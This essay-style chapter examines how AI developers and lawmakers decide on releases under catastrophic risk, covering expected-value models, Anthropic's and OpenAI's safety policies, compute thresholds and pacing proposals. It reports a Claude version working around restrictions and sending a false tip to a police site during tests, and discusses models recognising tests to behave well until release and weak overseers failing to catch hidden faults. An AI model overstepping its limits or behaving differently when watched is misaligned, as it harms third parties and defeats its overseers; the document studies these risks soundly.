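In 2014 Holden Karnofsky, then at the charity evaluator GiveWell, described two ways of handling such arguments. In "sequence thinking", a person follows a single chain of reasoning, makes a best guess at each step and accepts the result, however strange. In "cluster thinking", the person looks at the decision from several angles and limits how much each one can count, with tighter limits on the less reliable ones.

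Suppose a developer evaluates a release in four ways. An expected-value model that includes the distant future scores it at +1,000. The record of similar decisions gives −2, outside experts give −1, and ordinary norms against endangering other people give −5. The total is +992, so the model's score alone determines the decision. If each score is limited to between −5 and +5, the total is −3 and the developer holds back.

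Karnofsky prefers cluster thinking, which limits the weight of any one argument, for final decisions, and sequence thinking for finding and discussing new ideas. This seems sensible when one of the arguments is long and untestable. But the limits are hard to set without looking at the conclusions they lead to, and they can weaken an argument for caution as easily as one for taking a risk. A strict cluster thinker might have ignored the long, speculative argument that first made people worry about AI catastrophe, because experience and most experts gave little cause for concern at the time.

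### What the models are good for

Bostrom stated his objective and the outcomes he considered, so his critics could point out that he had left out future people and fates worse than death.

Models also show which questions deserve research. In the waiting-time table, discounting matters a lot when safety improves by 2% a year and hardly at all when it improves by 50%. Measuring how fast safety research lowers the risk would therefore be more useful than arguing about the discount rate. The corrections for the optimizer's curse and for model error are themselves expected-value calculations, so someone who rejects modelling altogether can't use them.

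Expected-value reasoning can also lead to caution. Jones's planner never uses a technology with a 2% annual risk, and someone who applies Binder's formula can wait for decades. Bostrom even arrives at something close to a precautionary rule. In one version of his model, nobody knows how risky the finished system is. The risk is equally likely to be 1%, 5%, 20%, 50%, 80%, 95% or 99%, an average of 50%. Developers test the system repeatedly as they make it safer, and the chance of failing each test equals the current risk. Under the best plan, developers launch soon if the system keeps passing and keep working on it if it fails, without fixing a launch date in advance.

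Under these assumptions, a single pass lowers the average risk from 50% to about 20%, even before counting any safety improvements. But a dangerous system might recognise the test and behave well until its release. If such a system always passed, the average risk would stay at 50% after a pass.

### Whose welfare counts

The AI safety researcher Hendrycks (2026), in *Suicidal Compassion*, makes a more political charge. He argues that utilitarians at AI companies, who want the greatest total well-being whoever has it, imagine "a cosmos filled with blissful AIs" and might risk human extinction to bring it about. Suppose a company can launch now or wait five years, with these chances:

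| Outcome | Launch now | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| People flourish | 60% | 80% |
| AI systems replace people and flourish | 30% | 10% |
| Nobody flourishes | 10% | 10% |

Someone who counts only the first outcome as a success should wait. Someone who counts the first two outcomes as equal successes gets a 90% chance of success either way, so they have no reason to wait, and even a small disadvantage to waiting would favour launching. A colleague who checked only the arithmetic would find nothing wrong with the calculation.

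*Utilitarianism / Extinction / EA's*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, recommends the article as well informed, but several commenters disagree. One argues that an AI system with the wrong goals would not maximise anyone's well-being, including that of other AI systems, so a utilitarian needs to solve the safety problem too. Another says that a utilitarian can favour human survival because AI systems may have no feelings, or bad ones. Commenters also complain that Hendrycks treats impartial concern for all beings as wrong because it leads to an unwelcome conclusion. They object that slave owners would have found its conclusions unwelcome too.

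These replies give a utilitarian good reasons not to hurry, but they depend on assumptions about AI that could be wrong. If someone built a system that reliably filled the world with happy machines, utilitarianism would again conflict with human survival.

Expected value is a method, and utilitarianism is one choice of what to put into it. A developer can count human extinction as a catastrophe whatever replaces us, and the calculation works just as well. Removing utilitarians from the decision wouldn't remove the danger. Bostrom's model gives weight only to people now alive and none to happy machines, and it can still favour launching at a 19% risk of killing all those people. But Hendrycks is right that a few employees could settle the question for everyone by what they enter as a loss. A company that uses such a calculation to justify a release should publish what it counted as a loss,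 so that outsiders can redo the calculation with their own survival included.

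## Precautionary rules now used for AI

AI companies seldom publish an expected-value calculation when they release a model. Instead, Anthropic and OpenAI each have a written policy that lists dangerous abilities, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon, and the safeguards required for a model that has them. Both companies have applied such safeguards before they knew that a model needed them. Governments use a cruder test based on the amount of computing power used to train a model. Most of these rules allow developers to release a model but impose narrower restrictions.

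### Safeguards without proof of danger

Anthropic's voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy, which dates from September 2023, groups safeguards into AI Safety Levels. In May 2025 the policy required level 3 safeguards for any model that had reached certain capability thresholds or that Anthropic had "not yet determined" to be far enough below them. One threshold was the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections* explains that the company applied level 3 to its new model, Claude Opus 4, without having settled whether the model needed it.

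Anthropic had tested whether the model helped people without expertise write better plans for acquiring a biological weapon. Those who used Opus 4 scored about 2.5 times as high as those who had only the internet. Someone with a good plan would still be far from having a weapon, but the result was too high for Anthropic to dismiss the danger. Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4, a less capable model, at level 2 on the same day as Opus 4, so the rule treated the two models differently.

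Level 2 relies on training a model to refuse dangerous requests and on protecting its weights from opportunistic thieves. Level 3 adds classifiers, which are separate AI programs that check conversations and block dangerous answers, and security strong enough to stop sophisticated criminals. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company began building the Level 3 safeguards while its previous model still didn't need them. Starting early let Anthropic take this precaution without holding Opus 4 back while engineers did the work.

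The running costs were also modest. In early 2025 Anthropic's researchers reported that a version of the classifiers made the model refuse an extra 0.38% of ordinary requests and raised computing costs by about 24%. Cheap safeguards need very little evidence to justify them. In the earlier release example, a safe release gains 1 and a catastrophe loses 99, so preventing a catastrophe is worth 100. Suppose that safeguards cost 0.01 and prevent 80% of catastrophes. They are worth having if

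p × 0.8 × 100 > 0.01

which is true whenever p is above one in 8,000. Two developers who put the danger at 0.1% and 10% disagree about whether to release the model, but both should add the safeguards.

OpenAI made a similar decision two months later about ChatGPT agent, a system that browses websites and carries out tasks. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model has "High" capability in biology if it could meaningfully help a novice create severe harm. OpenAI stated in *ChatGPT agent* that it had no "definitive evidence" that the system could do this but would treat it as High anyway. The system refuses suspicious requests and passes some to experts for review. Fortune (2025) quotes an OpenAI staff member who thought releasing it without such measures would have been "deeply irresponsible". OpenAI had warned in *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* that it expected its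 coming models to reach this level. It reports in *GPT-5* that it made the same decision about its next major model.

The two companies made almost the same decision for different reasons. Anthropic's rule covered models whose danger was undetermined, so the company had to act or break its policy. OpenAI describes its caution as a choice, which leaves it freer to choose differently next time. *Risky Business*, an assessment by NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, still praises OpenAI's decision as an example for other developers.

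Both companies control the exceptions to their rules. Anthropic gives some users access to models without classifier restrictions. This could help a vaccine laboratory, but its safety depends on how well Anthropic vets those users. Eight days before it released Opus 4, Anthropic also narrowed its level 3 security standard, which no longer required protection against theft by employees who already had access to systems that process the weights. Outsiders can do little to check whether companies meet such standards. *ChatGPT Agent*, a critical review of OpenAI's safeguards, calls a claim to have met the company's High security standard "basically unfalsifiable from the outside".

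It is also hard to say what evidence would show that the safeguards were unnecessary. If nobody uses the model to make a weapon, the safeguards may have worked, the model may have been no help, or nobody may have tried. A controlled trial in which novices used an unrestricted version could settle whether the model helps them, at least for the tasks in the trial. The strength of the safeguards is easier to test, because a company can set a goal that anyone with access to the results can check. For example, Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* describes a plan to build an automated system that finds ways past the classifiers at least as well as everyone in the company's public bounty programme combined. Anthropic set a deadline of January 2027 and finished in October 2026.

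### Commitments that companies have loosened

Anthropic had also promised to pause development and deployment if a model was about to reach the next level and the required safeguards weren't ready. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect that February, dropped the promise. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company argues that some commitments make sense only if competitors match them, since otherwise it would fall behind and a less careful company might lead. Firstpost quotes Anthropic blaming "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the employee who led the rewrite says another reason was that some of the old requirements were distorting the company's safety work.

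Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders regard this as a broken promise, and that some of them now consider all such promises worthless. They have a point. A promise to pause matters most when pausing is hard, and Anthropic withdrew its promise when competition made pausing harder. But the company did not lower the safeguards it already had. TIME reported that the new policy still committed Anthropic to delaying development if its leaders believed it was ahead in the race and the risk of catastrophe was significant. In the stag hunt described earlier, that amounts to holding back only when doing so won't give a rival the lead.

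OpenAI's framework has a similar exception. The April 2025 version lets OpenAI relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. The company must first confirm that the risks have changed, announce the decision publicly and judge that relaxing them won't meaningfully add to the overall risk. The exception is reasonable when one company's caution achieves nothing, but if every developer has one, a single careless release could lead all of them to relax their requirements.

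In place of the pause, Anthropic now publishes a list of non-binding safety goals and Risk Reports, which assess the overall danger from its models. The August *Risk Report* (2026) makes its case through a chain of claims stated in words instead of numbers. One claim is that severe, pervasive and undetected misalignment is "very unlikely". Misalignment means that a model pursues aims its developers didn't intend. Readers could take "very unlikely" to mean 5% or 0.1%, and if the threshold for release were 1%, those readings would lead to opposite decisions. The report lists ways it could be wrong, including that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes. It also includes a review of the assessment by Claude, which isn't independent because Claude is Anthropic's own model.

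Anthropic can still change the rules itself. It has issued four more versions since February, most recently *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), and the August report describes new thresholds for biological weapons and for automating AI research. Outside control over the reviews has increased somewhat since April, when Anthropic began letting its Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake in the company, request external reviews of Risk Reports and approve the reviewers.

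### Testing without the internet

Some precautions are adopted after an accident. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published by Anthropic in October 2026, describes how Claude acted on real websites during tests and in work for staff. In most cases the model worked around a restriction. In July, for example, one version sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, though the tip ended up as spam. Anthropic considered the harm from the cases minimal, but it suspended live internet access in every internal evaluation.

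People can apply this rule without estimating how dangerous a particular test is. It prevents any accident that needs a live connection, including kinds nobody has thought of. Judging each test separately would probably have worked less well, because the staff who ran the original tests presumably thought those tests were safe.

Imitation websites make tests less realistic because they leave out much of what a model meets in ordinary use, and a model that recognises an imitation may behave better than it otherwise would. Customers' copies of Claude still use the internet, so the rule may shift some of the danger from the laboratory to the public. Anthropic can lift the suspension at any time, and it can also find out whether the rule is too broad. If models cause problems online that the offline tests missed, the company will know that it needs better imitations or a small, closely supervised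 internet connection for testing.

### Six weeks and 14 days

The two speed limits that Amodei announced in November 2026 end under different conditions. The delay to pretraining ends when Anthropic is satisfied. Lotz reports that the company mainly wanted time to protect the model's weights and improve its alignment, and Reuters' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) adds that Anthropic will wait longer if it isn't satisfied by January. The 14-day wait ends after a fixed time, whatever anyone has found. It gives people a chance to notice a new model's faults before the model helps build its successor.

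The AI Futures Project, which produced the AI 2027 scenario, used its latest model of AI progress to estimate what these measures would achieve. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reports that the six-week delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. The main assumption is that staff keep improving their methods while the training run waits, and that the run can use what they learn when it starts. In the model, the company therefore makes up most of the lost time. Lifland thinks the two-to-three-day estimate is slightly too low.

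The 14-day wait does more because it applies to every new model. Amodei wants the law to require a longer wait, initially 60 to 90 days. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) used the same group's model to estimate how much such a wait would delay superintelligence. The table combines their results with Lifland's.

| Wait after each new model | Delay until AI research is fully automated | Delay until nearly all office work is automated | Delay until superintelligence |
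|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 2 weeks | 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 to 90 days | 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days (for 60) |

These figures assume that companies keep to the wait throughout the period of rapid progress. The figure for the longer wait also assumes that it starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model, which Lifland calls generous. Gould and Bostock explain that the delays are still short because researchers keep using the best model already in use, which is only slightly worse than the new one. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, makes a rougher calculation in which all progress stops during each wait. Six generations of models would then take 84 days longer, a delay he considers hopelessly inadequate.

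The exact figures are not very reliable because they are medians of very wide ranges from a model its creators have revised several times this year. But it seems safe to say that neither wait would provide the extra "year or two" that Amodei hoped for in September.

The delay to dangerous capabilities is also a poor way to judge the pretraining decision, because Anthropic's stated purpose was to be better prepared when the model arrived. With the payoffs from the release example, a delay that lowers the payoff by 0.1 is worthwhile if better security and alignment reduce the chance of catastrophe by more than 0.1 percentage points. Six weeks of security work could plausibly do that even if the model arrived only two days later than otherwise.

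Outsiders can't easily tell whether Anthropic gave anything up by pausing. In the comments on StanislavKrym (2026), *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, one person suggests that the company may have just finished a round of pretraining and be using its computers for later stages of training anyway. Another replies that an employee would probably expose a fake pause. The independent evaluators who now work inside Anthropic could perhaps check whether the pause is real. The 14-day wait has a similar weakness, since the company decides which models advance the frontier and which research counts as improving capabilities. Debugging the code that trains the next model, for example, could be classified either way.

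Anthropic could test whether 14 days is long enough by recording how long after training each serious fault in a model comes to light. The wait gives staff time to respond if most faults appear within two weeks, but not if most take two months. Anthropic took two months to detect and report the Philadelphia case. One case proves little, but this one supports the longer wait over the one Anthropic adopted.

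Häggström's deeper objection is that Anthropic won't adopt the longer wait unless its competitors do the same. He thinks that a company on course to destroy the world should stop whatever its rivals do. Another commenter under StanislavKrym's post defends Anthropic with an example in which things go well with a probability of 80% if Anthropic builds the most powerful AI quickly and 60% if a rival does. Suppose that they go well with a probability of 95% if everyone stops, and that rivals follow Anthropic's example with probability s. Stopping alone is then better if

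0.95s + 0.6(1 − s) > 0.8

which requires s to be above 57%. That is a lot to expect of rivals. But, as in the stag hunt, if every company reasons this way, nobody stops. Longer restraint by one company is still possible over a single product. Constantin (2026), in *I take responsibility*, reports that Anthropic held back its Mythos model for four months.

### Training compute as a legal threshold

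Lawmakers wanted a test they could apply before anyone had studied a model. They chose training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train the model.

| Rule | Threshold | What a developer above it must do |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ operations | Notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure |
| President Biden's 2023 executive order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025 | 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences | Tell the federal government about training plans and safety tests |
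| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | 10²⁶ operations | Publish a report on each new model and disclose serious incidents; developers with revenue above $500 million must also publish and follow a safety policy |

These rules determine who must look for dangers and report them. None of them bans a model, so a false alarm leads to some testing and paperwork rather than the loss of a product.

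Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler argued in 2024 that compute makes a good first filter. More compute usually means more capability, developers know roughly how much they will use before they start, and outsiders can check the figure. A high threshold also exempts universities and small companies, which can't afford such large training runs. Heim and Koessler did not think compute should decide what safeguards a model needs. Sara Hooker, a machine-learning researcher, objected the same year that the relationship between compute and risk was too uncertain and changing too fast for a fixed threshold.

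For most language models, training takes about 6 operations for each parameter (an adjustable number in the model) and each token (a word or piece of a word in the training text). Meta's Llama 3.1, from July 2024, had 405 billion parameters and learned from about 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵

That is nearly four times the EU threshold. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from December 2024, uses only 37 billion of its parameters for each token, and it learned from 14.8 trillion tokens:

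6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴

DeepSeek-V3's training compute was a third of the EU threshold, so the rule did not cover it. The rule did cover Llama, which did worse than DeepSeek-V3 on most of the tests that DeepSeek reported.

DeepSeek had good reasons to save compute whatever the law said, but a developer could use the same methods to avoid regulation. It could also train a small model on the answers of a large one, or let a model reason for longer before it answers, which adds capability without more training compute. Banks did much the same when they met a leverage ratio by swapping safe assets for risky ones. Lawmakers have closed some of the gaps. California counts the compute a developer uses to modify an existing model, and the European Commission can classify a model as a systemic risk even if it is below the threshold. A developer above the threshold can also try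 to persuade the Commission that its model is not dangerous.

The thresholds also go out of date. Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score was falling about 13-fold a year. That is the cost of running models, and the compute needed for training may fall more slowly. Carlsmith used a 2024 estimate that the compute needed for a given level of performance was halving every eight months. The table shows how much compute it would take to match a model that needs 10²⁶ operations today.

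| Years from now | Halving every eight months | Falling 13-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.5 × 10²⁵ | 7.7 × 10²⁴ |
| 2 | 1.3 × 10²⁵ | 5.9 × 10²³ |
| 3 | 4.4 × 10²⁴ | 4.6 × 10²² |

After about 27 months at the slower rate, or 11 months at the faster one, a new model as capable as one at California's threshold today would fall below the EU's lower threshold.

The largest developers keep using more compute, so a fixed threshold also catches more and more ordinary models. Probably only a handful of models exceeded 10²⁵ when EU negotiators agreed on the figure in December 2023, and Epoch AI had counted more than 30 by June 2025. The Commission can change the figure, and California's technology department must review the state's definitions every year from 2027. But raising a threshold to exempt ordinary models would miss more of the efficient ones, and lowering it would do the reverse, so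 no single number can solve both problems.

Compute thresholds have one clear advantage over the companies' rules, because evidence can show that a threshold is wrong. Researchers can test models above and below the threshold for dangerous abilities and count the false alarms and missed dangers, as Aikman and colleagues did for banks.

### Limits stated as numbers

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wants developers to agree on limits based partly on perplexity, which is pretraining loss on a different scale. Developers would stop at the limit until they got better at understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think this would help but other limits would work better. A developer could game a perplexity limit, for instance, by training a highly capable model that never uses the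 letter Z. That model would predict ordinary text badly, so its perplexity would make it look weaker than it was.

They still consider perplexity harder to game than a safety case, which is a written argument that a model won't cause serious harm. In *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, Westover (2026) objects to making development depend on whether auditors accept such an argument. Nobody yet knows how to make a convincing one for a dangerously capable model, so auditors would have to rely on disputed judgements while under pressure to approve. Westover also worries about stopping too late, and compares the policy to driving towards a cliff and planning to brake near the edge. Both objections favour simple limits set well in advance, though someone still has to choose those limits.

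Other proposals limit the risk itself. Aviation regulators require any failure that would cause a catastrophic crash to have a probability below about one in a billion per flight hour. Simeon Campos and colleagues at SaferAI, a French nonprofit, suggested in 2025 that AI developers should likewise state how much risk they will accept, as a probability of a given amount of harm, and work out which capabilities and safeguards would keep them within that limit. The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is less demanding, because companies that sign it define levels of risk mainly by what a model can do and may choose whether to add numerical estimates.

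To use a limit of this kind, a developer needs a model of the harm. In December 2025 Steve Barrett, Malcolm Murray and colleagues published nine such models for cyberattacks. They divided each attack into steps, then asked experts, and AI systems imitating experts, how a model's score on hacking tests would change the number of attackers, their chance of success and the damage. In a much simpler version, suppose that 100 groups each attempt two attacks a year, 5% of attempts succeed and each success costs $3 million:

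100 × 2 × 0.05 × $3 million = $30 million a year

If a new AI model raises these figures to 150 groups, three attempts and an 8% success rate, the annual damage becomes

150 × 3 × 0.08 × $3 million = $108 million

The AI model adds $78 million a year in damage. A developer with a limit of $50 million would have to strengthen its safeguards or hold the model back. If the success rate rises only to 5.5%, the added damage is about $44 million, which is within the limit. The decision depends on a difference of 2.5 percentage points that experts can only guess at before release.

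Unlike a verbal claim that harm is "very unlikely", this estimate can be checked. Insurers and police already record cyberattacks, so the developer can compare the forecast with the damage and correct it. No such record exists for estimating the chance that AI escapes human control. Joshua Engels, David Baek and colleagues tried to supply some evidence in 2025 by having weaker AI systems oversee stronger ones in games. When the stronger system was 400 points ahead on the scale that ranks chess players, they estimated that oversight would succeed about 52% of the time in debates but only about 10% of the time in finding hidden faults in code. Anyone who uses these results to estimate risk has to decide which game is more like the real problem, and that choice alone changes the chance of failure from about 48% to about 90%.

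In 2024, Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung proposed a compromise in which companies would use numerical risk limits to help choose their capability thresholds, but would not base release decisions directly on risk estimates until those became more reliable. For example, a company that accepted a lower risk of a biological attack would require safeguards for less capable models. The risk limit would influence the rule without giving staff a figure they could adjust on the day of the release.
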